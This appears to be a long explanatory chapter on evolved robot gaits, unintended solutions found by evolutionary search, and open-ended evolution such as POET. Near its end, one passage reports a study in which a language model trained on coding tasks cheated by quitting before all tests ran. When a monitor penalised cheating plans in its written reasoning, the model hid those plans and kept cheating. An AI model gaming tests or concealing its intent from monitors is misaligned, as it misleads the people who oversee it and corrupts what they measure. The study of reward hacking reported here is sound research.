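In the four conditions with damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds. The slowest 5% of the tests took more than 134 seconds. The undamaged robot needed only three trials and 24 seconds. It needed more than one trial because it walked more slowly in reality than in simulation, so the procedure compensates for the reality gap as well as for damage.

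The tripod gait is a weak baseline because it is a fixed pattern that cannot respond to a missing leg, and Cully and colleagues include it only for reference. They made a more informative comparison in simulation, where they removed one leg at a time and replaced parts of the method. The speeds are medians in metres per second.

| How the damaged robot searched | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
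|---|---|---|
| The full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random choice of gaits from the map | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian optimisation in the map, without simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient in the map | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian optimisation of all 36 numbers | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient on all 36 numbers | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Most of the benefit comes from the map. Picking gaits from it at random gave four-fifths of the full method's walking speed after 17 trials, because nearly everything in the map walks and many of the gaits make little use of the missing leg. Choosing the trials more cleverly adds the rest. Comparing the methods at 17 trials is unfair to policy gradient, which here uses 15 trials for every step, but it was still far behind after 150 trials when it had to search all 36 numbers.

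Cully and colleagues got similar results when they built maps from other features, including the tilt of the body and the energy used by each leg, and even from six features drawn at random from a list of 63. Maps built on flat ground also helped the simulated robot on slopes.

A damaged robot can use only the kinds of behaviour that its map contains. In a parallel experiment, a robot arm with eight joints had to drop a ball into a bin after various joints had jammed or shifted. It succeeded in every test for 12 of the 14 kinds of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of tests for the other two, where the map didn't contain the movements that would have worked. The hexapod had an easier problem because a six-legged robot has many ways to walk on five or four legs.

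Evolution had, in effect, already selected for walking without a given leg, which helped the hexapod recover from damage even though no trial had involved a broken robot. The map reserves cells for gaits in which a given foot rarely or never touches the ground, and the program had selected the fastest gait in each of those cells. When the hexapod lost its left middle leg, the good gaits that remained were largely in the cells for gaits that used that leg least. The designers had chosen a varied map in the hope that it would allow this kind of recovery.

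### Walking on elbows

One cell of the hexapod's map stood for gaits in which none of the six feet ever touches the ground. The team assumed this cell would stay empty, but in the finished map it contained a gait. The video showed that the simulated robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

The robot starts on its feet, but Lehman and colleagues explain that the program ignored the first few tenths of a second to measure the settled gait rather than the starting position. Ignoring that time probably did not affect the result. If the program rounded each foot's time on the ground to the nearest of the five classes, up to 0.6 seconds of contact in a five-second trial would have counted as zero anyway.

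The task for that cell was to travel as fast as possible without using the feet, and the robot met this goal by walking on its elbows, a solution nobody had considered. Lehman and colleagues class this as an unexpected but valid result, separate from those that exploited a bug or a badly chosen score.

The elbow walker does show, though, that the description can fail to serve its purpose. Foot contact was supposed to indicate how much each leg takes part in a gait, but the elbow walker has a zero for every leg even though it moves entirely by using its legs. This gait might help a robot that had lost all its feet but not one whose leg motors had failed, although the six zeros fit both cases.

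The elbow walk isn't a new capability either, because selection in that cell rewarded moving without feet, and that is all the gait does. Being able to move after landing upside down would be a better candidate, since every trial began with the robot upright. To confirm that ability, someone would have to start the robot, preferably the real one, on its back and see whether the gait still moves it.

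## Evolved behaviour that the designers did not intend

The elbow walker did what its cell in the map required, in a way nobody had considered. Other surprising results looked like successes until someone watched the robot. Asking what the search used to get its high score helps to tell these cases apart. The search may have used a gap between the score and the aim, an error in the simulator, a physical effect that the designers had ignored, or a good strategy they hadn't thought of.

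### Scores that reward something else

Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) presented simulated creatures made of connected blocks, whose bodies and controllers evolved together. Selection produced many lifelike ways of swimming, walking and jumping, but the project's outtakes also show creatures that scored well by other means.

The score for walking was a creature's average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures at first evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. When a uniform tower tips over, its centre of mass moves sideways by half the tower's height. A 2-metre tower therefore moves 1 metre, averaging 10 centimetres a second, and a tower twice as tall scores twice as much. Some creatures also somersaulted as they landed, which carried them farther.

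Falling is much easier to evolve than walking. Every mutation that makes a block slightly taller raises the score slightly, so selection can build on it, whereas a leg is of little use until several joints move in a suitable order. Sims removed the reward for falling by letting each creature collapse before its trial. The simulator ran without friction or muscle forces until the centre of mass stopped sinking, so a tower began its trial lying on the ground.

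When Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, he first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but some produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored creatures by the greatest height reached by the block that was lowest at the start, so a tower that stood still scored nothing.

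Some of the new scores were nearly ten times as high as before, and Krcah found out why only when he watched the creatures. Each had a heavy head on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung into the air. Because the foot had been the lowest block at the start, its height counted as a jump. The second scoring method had the same weakness as the first, because a taller creature could still score higher without jumping. Measuring whichever block was lowest at each moment would have fixed this, since a somersaulting creature's head is near the ground while its foot is in the air.

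Rodney's tail-swinging is another such case, and it happened on a real robot. In all of these cases, the physics was correct and the score measured exactly what the experimenters had designed it to measure.

### Errors in simulated physics

Some of Sims's creatures got their energy from the simulator. A simulator divides time into short steps, and the Euler method, which Sims used at first, treats speed and acceleration as constant within each step. For a weight bouncing on a spring, this multiplies the energy at every step by

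1 + (ω × h)²

where h is the length of the step in seconds and ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4% in energy every second, which a little friction would hide. A weight that bounces ten times a second has about 50 times its original energy after one second.

The same kind of error as in the weight on a spring explains the swimming creatures that Lehman and colleagues describe. The method worked well for ordinary movement, but some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. Other creatures, which Sims was selecting for jumping, knocked the corners of two body parts together. This triggered an error in the collision code that threw them into the air. Sims's finished system used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and shortens the time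 step when necessary.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that they would be more stable. Evolution reduced the robots to only a few cells, which gave them very long time steps.

When the simulator's time step was long, the robots' bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator checked for a collision and pushed them out. A cell moving downwards at 50 centimetres a second can sink half a millimetre in a time step of one thousandth of a second, and 5 millimetres in a time step ten times as long. If the simulator pushes back like a spring, with a force proportional to the depth, the energy it adds grows with the square of the depth, so the longer time step can supply 100 times as much. This added energy made the robots vibrate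 and drift quickly across the ground.

Most simulator errors are the same for every controller in the population, but here the genome affected the size of the error because it set the number of cells, which determined the time step. Selection could therefore increase the error as well as exploit it. The team responded by increasing the damping at the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing how the simulator chose its time steps.

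### Physics that the designers had ignored

An outside force can still move a robot part after its own means of movement has been disabled. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the MAP-Elites algorithm searched for movements that would let a robot arm move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The experimenters then disabled the gripper so it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box around. But the search found a fast sweeping movement that struck the box in just the right way to force the fingers apart. The fingers then held the box firmly, and the arm could carry it to many places. Lehman and colleagues don't say whether this arm was real or simulated.

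In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a robot arm called OSCAR-6 to a target in mid-air. After a change to the software, evolution took five times as long as before. The change had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could not turn directly towards distant targets. The evolved controllers turned the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, and inertia turned the whole robot slightly towards the target. They repeated this until the arm reached the target.

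The robot arm probably turned much as a person can turn on a swivel chair, by moving both arms slowly in one direction and quickly in the other. Only the quick movement is strong enough to overcome the chair's friction. The Neural Networks Research Group's *Robot Control* describes the group's work on reaching with an arm as simulated, so the simulator must have included enough physics for this to work. The evolved solution also hid the fault, since the researchers would probably have checked the motor sooner if the arm had failed to reach its targets.

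### Thompson's circuit without a clock

A simulated robot can use only the physics that somebody has programmed. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted to let evolution use all the physics of a real electronic chip. His 1996 paper, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, reported the result. He used a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can set. The genome's 1,800 bits configured a ten-by-ten corner of the grid.

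The circuit had to produce one steady voltage for a 1-kilohertz tone and a different one for a 10-kilohertz tone. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson gave the circuit no clock and no parts outside the chip. A signal crosses one cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts at least 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible. The search tested 50 circuits per generation, each for five seconds, and took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit worked without visible errors.

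Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed. A program held cells at a constant value, one after another, and kept each change if the circuit still worked as well as before. Only 32 cells could not be held constant without making the circuit worse. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding them constant still degraded the circuit, in one case severely. They probably affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

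The chip's cells were designed as digital switches, which are either on or off, but they consist of transistors whose voltages vary continuously. Engineers normally set rules that prevent this variation from affecting a circuit. The genetic algorithm had no such rules, so it could select any circuit that separated the tones, whatever physical effect made it work.

Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit exploited manufacturing peculiarities of its chip and worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory. Thompson reports milder limits. The circuit worked perfectly over a 10°C range, which was the range the population had experienced during evolution. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored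 perfect performance. Thompson expected problems on other chips too, but he did not test the circuit on a second chip in this paper.

### Oscillators and an accidental radio

A few years later, Paul Layzell tried to evolve oscillators on a board of programmable switches and ten transistors. An oscillator produces a regular signal without a regular input, as a central pattern generator does for a walking animal. Bird and Layzell explain in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the target was to oscillate at 25 kilohertz without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing.

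Random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate, so selection had nothing to work on, much as with Rodney's legs. Layzell solved this by giving points for any strong output, even noise. The score was

score = a + k × (lowest f / highest f) × (T − |T − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency over 20 readings, T the target frequency and k a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest frequency rewards a steady signal. If the frequency was 60 hertz or less, the circuit received only a, which prevented it from scoring with the 50-hertz hum of the mains supply.

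Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits did not oscillate stably but got high scores by amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The tracks on the printed circuit board served as an aerial, connected through an open switch with extremely high resistance.

All 20 readings took only two thousandths of a second, so a signal only had to look steady for that long. Suppose a signal averages 20 kilohertz and its lowest reading is 80% of its highest. It gets 0.8 × 20 = 16 points for every 25 that a perfect oscillator would get from that part of the formula, plus any points for strength. The physical effect was real, but these circuits benefited from it because the formula gave points for a signal picked up from elsewhere. Measuring for longer, or with the nearby computers switched off, would probably have exposed them.

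Even the real oscillators depended on their surroundings. Some stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after the computer reset the circuit's switches, whether or not the iron was plugged in, but only if it set them in the original order. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because it formed part of the circuit.

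### Strategies that worked as intended

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built simple robots with two wheels and two light sensors. Each wheel's speed depended on the sensor readings, and evolution set how strongly the readings affected each wheel. A well-known way to make such a robot seek light is to connect each sensor to the wheel on the opposite side. Light on the left then speeds up the right wheel and turns the robot left. Watson and Ficici wanted to know whether evolution would find this solution.

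Their robots reached the light, but some drove towards it backwards, a little like Rodney. Others spun in loops that drifted towards the light, which works if the loops are slightly wider while the robot heads towards the light than while it heads away. For example, a half turn with a radius of 6 centimetres moves the robot 12 centimetres towards the light, and a half turn back with a radius of 5 centimetres moves it 10 centimetres away, so each loop brings it 2 centimetres closer.

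According to Lehman and colleagues, far more genomes produced spinning than the standard solution, which needs a delicate balance between the wheels. Spinning also kept working at higher motor speeds and was less affected by differences between individual robots, and robots that spun were less likely to get stuck in corners. Spinning was probably the better design for these robots, even though it looks wasteful.

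Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved groups of small wheeled robots, some real and some simulated, to find food and avoid poison. Both were marked by red lights, and the robots could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot also had a blue lamp that the others could see. Under conditions that favoured cooperation, the robots evolved to light their lamps near the food.

In some groups that had come to associate blue with food, competing robots evolved to light their lamps at the poison. This makes sense if parents are chosen by comparing scores, because a robot gains an advantage when its rivals score badly. In other experiments, the researchers expected competing robots to keep their lamps off, but some lit them after finding food and drove behind it, where the others could not see the light. The account of this hiding rests on personal communication, so it is weaker evidence than the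 rest. A controller can produce all of this behaviour without intention, by linking one sensor reading to the lamp and another to the wheels.

### Exploits, unintended solutions and new capabilities

Whether a case is an exploit depends on whether the behaviour did the task as the experimenters meant it.

| Case | Real hardware? | What the search made use of | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers that fell over | No | Loose score | Exploit |
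| Motionless towers and somersaulting jumpers | No | Loose score | Exploit |
| Twitching swimmers and jumpers that struck themselves | No | Simulator error | Exploit |
| Vibrating soft robots | No | Simulator error | Exploit |
| Gripper forced open | Not stated | Outside force on the fingers | Unintended solution |
| Arm turned by its elbow | No | Inertia | Unintended solution |
| Tone circuit without a clock | Yes | Analogue effects in the chip | Unintended solution |
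| Circuits that picked up radio signals | Yes | Loose score and stray signals | Exploit |
| Spinning and reversing light-seekers | Yes | Movements that many genomes produce | Unintended solution |
| Hidden and false signals | Both real and simulated robots | Other robots' responses | Unintended solution |

Two of these cases are debatable. If the researchers disabled the gripper to study how an arm moves a box without grasping it, the forced grip defeated the purpose of the experiment, although the box did reach its target positions. Thompson's circuit is unintended only in how it works, because he set up the experiment to allow unconventional designs. It would have counted as a failure if he had asked for a circuit that worked on any chip of that type.

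Solutions evolved on real hardware can't exploit simulator errors, but they can still exploit a loosely defined fitness score, as the radio circuits and Rodney's tail-swinging show. They can also come to depend on physical effects of the hardware, such as the order in which a computer sets the switches on a board or the quirks of particular transistors.

None of the experiments in the table demonstrated a new capability, meaning a useful ability that nobody had selected for. The spinning robots worked under new conditions, but they were still finding a light, which selection had rewarded. The false signals helped robots compete with others, and success in that competition was part of the score.

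Bird and Layzell call the radio circuits only the second device to have built a new kind of sensor for itself. Gordon Pask demonstrated the first in 1958, an electrochemical device in which threads of iron grew in a solution. Pask rewarded useful growth with more electric current, and after about half a day the device could tell a tone of 50 hertz from one of 100. Layzell's circuits became sensitive to radio waves although nobody had selected them for it. But Bird and Layzell report that this sensitivity only helped the circuits raise a score meant to reward something else. To support the claim that the circuits built a sensor, someone would have to show that a circuit could use radio signals to do a job.

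Bird and Layzell also argue that no simulation could produce a new kind of sensor. A programmer has to specify in advance how every simulated sensor responds to the world, so a simulated transistor cannot pick up radio waves unless the programmer has included them. This argument is convincing for sensors but weaker for movement, since the whipping arm and the elbow walker both used simulated physics in ways nobody had planned.

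### Why surprises are to be expected

An experimenter who wants to evolve jumping can score creatures by the height of their centre of gravity. This works well when all the creatures are about 15 centimetres tall, because one can then score much higher than another only by jumping. But selection favours anything that raises the score, including a taller body, so the score becomes a worse measure of jumping as the search gets better at raising it. A uniform tower's centre of gravity, for example, rises by 1 centimetre for every 2 centimetres added to its height, without any jump.

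Lehman and colleagues connect such cases with Goodhart's law, usually stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law accounts well for all the exploits that come from a loosely defined score. It can be stretched a little to cover simulator errors, since success in a simulator is a stand-in for success in the world. But it doesn't explain the spinning robots or the whipping arm, where the results were surprising even though the scores measured what the experimenters wanted.

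Those cases fit a different explanation, which is that the search doesn't follow the habits of human designers. Thompson describes how electronics engineers build a system from separate parts and restrict how those parts affect each other. Without these restrictions, the mathematics would be unmanageable. A genetic algorithm only has to test each circuit, so it can use arrangements that no engineer could have calculated. A designer also starts from the textbook solution, while a random search is more likely to start from whatever most genomes produce, which for Watson and Ficici's robots was spinning.

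An evolutionary search is free of human habits only in the parts of the design that the designers leave open. Two timing rules were enough to force the six-legged robot Ragno into a tripod gait, so that result was predictable. Sims let the body evolve as well as the controller, so a tower that moved by falling over could evolve. A fixed six-legged body would have gained very little by falling. The search also has a bias of its own, because it tends to find designs it can reach through small improvements.

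Lehman and colleagues also give a more general reason, though it explains the least. Computer scientists have proved that for many programs, no method can predict the outcome except running them. But the proofs concern programs in general, including ones that might run forever, while a ten-second trial of a robot always ends. Unpredictability also isn't enough to make a result surprising, since nobody is surprised by the next number from a good random number generator. And some of the best stories were easy to predict in principle. Even a child who plays with blocks knows that a tall tower can fall over, but the experimenters hadn't asked what else would score well. The theory does support the practical advice to watch the robots instead of trusting the design.

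### What 32 anecdotes can show

Most of these cases come from one collection by Lehman and colleagues, and the way they assembled it affects what can be concluded from it. They asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, which includes work by more than 50 researchers. The contributors of the chosen stories became co-authors and gave first-hand accounts, which are better evidence than the oral retellings that circulated before.

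The collection includes only results that somebody found surprising, and it does not count the runs that went as planned. Ninety surprises could have come from 180 runs or from 90,000. The collection is therefore good evidence that surprises happen in many different systems, but almost no evidence of how often. A set of examples selected for being surprising cannot support Lehman and colleagues' suggestion that surprise may be a universal property of complex evolving systems.

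Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix a bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version, so the literature probably makes surprises look rarer than they are. They also think the most common kind of surprise is probably a mismatch between the score and the aim. This is a reasonable judgement from experienced people, but they have not measured it. They propose surveying researchers about how often they are surprised.

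Researchers occasionally report counts for individual experiments. Layzell's board produced real oscillators in 10 of 20 runs, but Bird and Layzell say only that "some" circuits picked up radio signals. To estimate how often a search finds unintended ways to score well, experimenters would have to make many runs, inspect every winner and report them all, including the ordinary ones.

Hindsight is also a problem, because once a reader knows that a score for speed produced falling towers, the result seems obvious. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to make allowances for this, and they consider the experimenters well placed to report their own surprise. That is fair for a surprise noted at the time, but some of the stories were more than 20 years old and may have become more striking through retelling. Watson and Ficici's result is more convincing than most in this respect, because they set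 out to see whether one particular solution would appear, and it often didn't.

### Repairs and their limits

When a score rewards unintended behaviour, designers usually revise it. Sims needed only one change to stop the towers from winning, but Krcah's change led to the somersaults. A new score excludes the exploit that somebody has seen, and the search then finds the next easiest way to score well, which may not be the intended one.

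The same can happen with a simulator. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and their model of the forces between atoms provided the score. The search put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected the model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. A model can be accurate enough for the arrangements physicists usually consider and still fail badly on the ones a search finds.

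Designers can sometimes remove an exploit before it spreads. Thompson scored each circuit by how much its average output differed between the two tones. A circuit that just connected the input to the output should have scored zero, but the response of his measuring equipment differed by about 0.7% between the tones, which was enough to trap the search in these useless circuits. Thompson adjusted the formula so that they scored zero.

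Varying the trials can discourage solutions that depend on accidental details. Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. Jakobi's varied simulations follow the same principle. The tests would take no longer because all the chips could run at once. Thompson acknowledged that this might not work, since no test can include every combination of conditions.

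In an experiment by Charles Ofria, evolution got past even a repair of this kind. Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system tested the mutant separately and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose again. The test always used the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed.

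Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could copy itself quickly afterwards. He finally succeeded by measuring the copying speed of every organism during normal operation and removing any that was faster than its ancestors. The separate test had failed because selection favoured any program that passed it, which made the test part of the score.

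Lehman and colleagues recommend that experimenters look for loopholes in their own set-up and regularly watch the evolved behaviour. Krcah found the somersaults by watching, when the result looked like a great success from the numbers alone. Watching works best when a person can recognise a good result at a glance. Anyone can see that a pole is not jumping, but Thompson's circuit looked perfect on the oscilloscope, and only further tests showed how much it depended on temperature and its position on the chip.

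Every restriction also removes some legitimate solutions. Bird and Layzell note that a more constrained search would produce circuits easier to understand, but would lose the advantages of unconventional design. The same unconstrained search that produced the radio also produced ten working oscillators without capacitors. Designers who need a dependable product will usually accept losing such solutions, while those looking for new ideas may prefer to sort the results by hand.

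### The same pattern in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this behaviour specification gaming or reward hacking. Any method that searches hard for a high score will also find high scores that nobody intended, whether or not it uses parents, crossover or mutation. Evolution strategies fall between genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning, since they estimate a direction of improvement much as policy gradients do. Lehman and colleagues describe how a group at the University of Freiburg used one to play the video game Q*bert. It found a sequence of moves after which the game failed to advance to the next level and kept adding points. The best known score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

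Recent examples come from language models that learn to write software. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, rewarding code that passed a set of tests. The model learned to make the program quit before all the tests had run, which the system counted as success. Years earlier, GenProg, a genetic algorithm that repairs faulty programs, had produced a very similar result. Given a faulty list-sorting program, it made the program return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

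Baker and colleagues also tried to stop the cheating. The model wrote out its reasoning before it answered, so they lowered the reward whenever a second model found a plan to cheat in that text. With strong enough training, the plans largely disappeared from the text, but the model kept cheating. Ofria's programs had similarly passed his test and kept copying themselves faster.

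## Open-ended evolution and the search for new capabilities

In the runs that produced Rodney's walk and AIBO's trot, the body, the task and the score stayed the same, so once the robot walked well, more trials could only make the gait a little faster. Such a search has few chances to produce an ability that nobody selected for, and none of the surprising robots and circuits clearly showed one. Open-ended evolution is an attempt to create a process that keeps producing new and more complex forms or behaviours for as long as it runs.

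Open-ended evolution is modeled on life on Earth. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of about a trillion species of microbes alone, all from a process that apparently continues. The idea comes from artificial life, a field that studies living systems by building artificial ones, mostly in software. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) traces the phrase "open-ended evolution" to work by Lindgren and Ray in the 1990s.

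Novelty search drops the goal and MAP-Elites keeps many solutions, but neither changes the robot's environment. The hexapod's map could hold at most 15,625 gaits, and every one in it evolved on the same flat floor.

### When is something new?

Novelty alone is too easy to produce. A program could output strides of 10 centimetres, then 10.1, then 10.11, and never repeat itself. Packard and colleagues describe a real example, a simple system by Hintze that keeps producing new but statistically similar entities.

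Artificial life researchers have therefore tried to list the kinds of novelty that matter. A workshop in York named two main ones: a continuing supply of useful new adaptations and a continuing growth of complexity. Packard and colleagues later replaced these with four categories:

- interesting new kinds of entities and interactions
- improvements in the ability to evolve
- major transitions, in which separate organisms combine into a larger whole that reproduces as one
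- changes in meaning, such as shifts in what the tags on web services refer to

They admit that the word "interesting" makes the first category vague and subjective, and they did not agree on how best to divide the subject. According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), researchers still have no full consensus on a definition.

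Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, take a different approach. Instead of listing kinds of novelty, these researchers at Google DeepMind ask how well an observer can predict what the system will produce. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting result number T after seeing the first t results. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

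Novelty: for every t and every later T, some still later T′ has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

Learnability: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

So an observer who stops watching will always find later results that are harder to predict, while one who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given result. Random noise on a television screen fails the first condition because the observer soon learns everything there is to learn about it. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random channels fails the second because the old channels don't help predict the next.

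Whether a robot counts as open-ended can depend on the observer. Suppose a robot clears a hurdle that is 1 centimetre higher every month. One observer watches until month t and predicts that the height in any later month T will be the same as the last one seen. The error is T − t centimetres, which grows with T and shrinks with t, so the robot is open-ended for this observer. It is not open-ended for an observer who notices the trend, because after two months that observer can predict every later height exactly.

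The first condition is also weaker than it looks, because the error only has to keep rising. It could go from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and so on without ever reaching 2. The definition also doesn't specify what is interesting, because the observer decides which errors count. Hughes and colleagues accept this and treat humans as the most important observers.

A system can be open-ended in this sense even if it does only one thing. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program, played only the board game Go, but Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised human experts and that they could learn from.

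### Counting what lasts

The artificial life approach has an older measure, which needs no observer. Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, introduced it, and Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, turned it into a test. The idea is that a useful innovation persists. The experimenter chooses what to count as a component, such as a genome or a family of species, and gives each one a counter that rises by one for every time step in which the component exists. Four statistics follow:

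diversity = number of components present

total activity = sum of their counters

mean activity = total activity / diversity

new activity = (sum of the counters between a₀ and a₁) / diversity

The limits a₀ and a₁ pick out components that have lasted long enough to look useful but are still fairly new. Suppose three genomes have existed for 10, 6 and 2 steps. Diversity is 3, total activity is 18 and mean activity is 6. If the limits are 5 and 8, only the second genome's activity falls between them, so new activity is 6/3 = 2.

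To set the lower limit, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" of the system. The shadow has the same number of births and deaths at the same times as the real system, but the genomes that reproduce and die are chosen at random. If genomes in the shadow rarely last more than four steps, one that lasts six in the real system probably does so because it is useful.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
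|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive evolution | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| 2: bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3: unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

In the third class, useful novelties keep appearing and total activity grows without limit. Bedau and colleagues found this pattern in the fossil record but not in Echo, Holland's artificial ecology. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* adds that Tierra, Ray's world of self-copying programs, did not show it either.

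*Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* reports that a later system, Channon's artificial world Geb, was the first to pass the test. Geb is a grid of 20 by 20 squares whose inhabitants can reproduce, fight, turn left or right, and move forward. It has no fitness function, so an inhabitant's success depends entirely on what the others do. Channon then found the test's main fault in its shadow method, corrected it, and reports that Geb passed the corrected version too.

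Geb's inhabitants have only five actions, so passing the test does not imply an unlimited range of abilities. Packard and colleagues also report that the complexity of Geb's most complex individuals grew only logarithmically with the size of the world or the maximum size of their brains, whichever was more limiting. If complexity rises by one unit each time that limit doubles, gaining ten units requires raising the limit about a thousandfold.

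The test has more general weaknesses. No finite record can prove that growth is unbounded, since growth may level off after the record ends. The experimenter also has to define in advance what counts as a component, which is awkward when the aim is to detect something unforeseen. If the components are the cells of the hexapod's map, diversity cannot exceed the number of cells, whatever the robot does. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends the test as the best available but notes that it cannot show whether new traits build on earlier ones.

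To apply the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues, an experimenter could train a prediction program on the first 100 gaits of a run, then on the first 200, and compare its errors on later gaits. The run meets the definition if the errors fall with more training and rise for gaits further in the future. The experimenter has to choose the measure of error before looking at the system, because otherwise they could pick one that makes almost any output qualify.

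### POET: terrains that evolve with their walkers

The best-known attempt to make walking open-ended is POET, a program that changes the ground as well as the controller. Wang, Lehman and colleagues developed it at Uber and described it in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019). The team included Stanley and Clune, so POET drew directly on novelty search and MAP-Elites.

The walker is a simulated two-legged robot in a two-dimensional world, with a motor in each hip and knee. Its neural network receives 24 readings, ten of them from rangefinders that detect the ground ahead. The walker scores points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or using force, and loses 100 if it falls. A terrain counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

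A terrain has a genome of its own, which sets the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the size and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET works as follows:

1. It starts with one flat terrain and one walker with a random network.
2. In every iteration, it trains each walker on its own terrain with one step of an evolution strategy, which tests 512 slightly different networks.
3. At intervals, it makes mutated copies of terrains whose walkers score at least 200. One mutation might widen the largest gap by 0.4 units.
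4. It tries the parent terrain's walker on each copy, and discards the copy if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it gives priority to terrains unlike those it already has.
5. It pairs each accepted terrain with a copy of a walker, which then trains there. When there are more than 20 active terrains, the oldest ones drop out.
6. At intervals, it tries each walker on the other terrains, both as it is and after one more training step. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

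The filter in step 4 deals with the bootstrap problem that Rodney's designers faced. Suppose a walker scores 20 on a new terrain with huge gaps, 140 on one with gaps slightly wider than before, and 310 on a gentler one. POET keeps only the second, because training would have almost nothing to improve on in the first and the walker would learn nothing from the third.

Only the terrains evolve by mutation and selection in the ordinary sense. Most of the walkers' improvement comes from the evolution strategy. The experiment was done entirely in simulation, and a run of up to 25,200 iterations took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

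### Could direct training have done the same?

Wang and colleagues took terrains that POET had solved and trained new walkers on them from scratch, using the same evolution strategy. They made five attempts at each terrain.

| Terrain that POET had solved | Best score in five direct attempts |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough hills | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 |
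| Rough ground with gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

All of these scores are far below the 230 points that POET's walkers had exceeded. The directly trained walkers moved forward to the first serious obstacle and then stood still until time ran out. Standing still scores nothing, but a failed jump loses 100 points, so nearly every small change towards jumping lowered the score.

In a harder test, each new walker trained on a series of terrains that led step by step from flat ground to the target. This worked fairly often on the easiest targets but failed on the more difficult ones. The comparison favours POET in two ways. Wang and colleagues gave each attempt as much training as POET had spent on the terrain's direct line of ancestors, including transfers, but POET had also been training walkers on many other terrains, any of which might have supplied a useful transfer. They also chose the target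 terrains because POET had solved them. Someone who needs a walker for one particular terrain cannot count on POET to produce that terrain.

The transfers were essential for solving POET's most difficult category of terrain, which combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground. When Wang and colleagues switched the transfers off in three further runs, POET solved none of these terrains.

In one case, a transfer replaced a kneeling gait with an upright one. The walker on flat ground moved in a kneeling posture. At iteration 400, POET produced a copy of that terrain with small stumps, and the walker's copy kept tripping over them. Over several hundred iterations, it learned to stand up and step over them. At iteration 1,175, POET tried this upright walker on the flat terrain, where it beat the kneeling one and replaced it. After 3,000 iterations of training, the upright gait scored 349,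 while the kneeling gait, trained for as long without transfers, scored 309.

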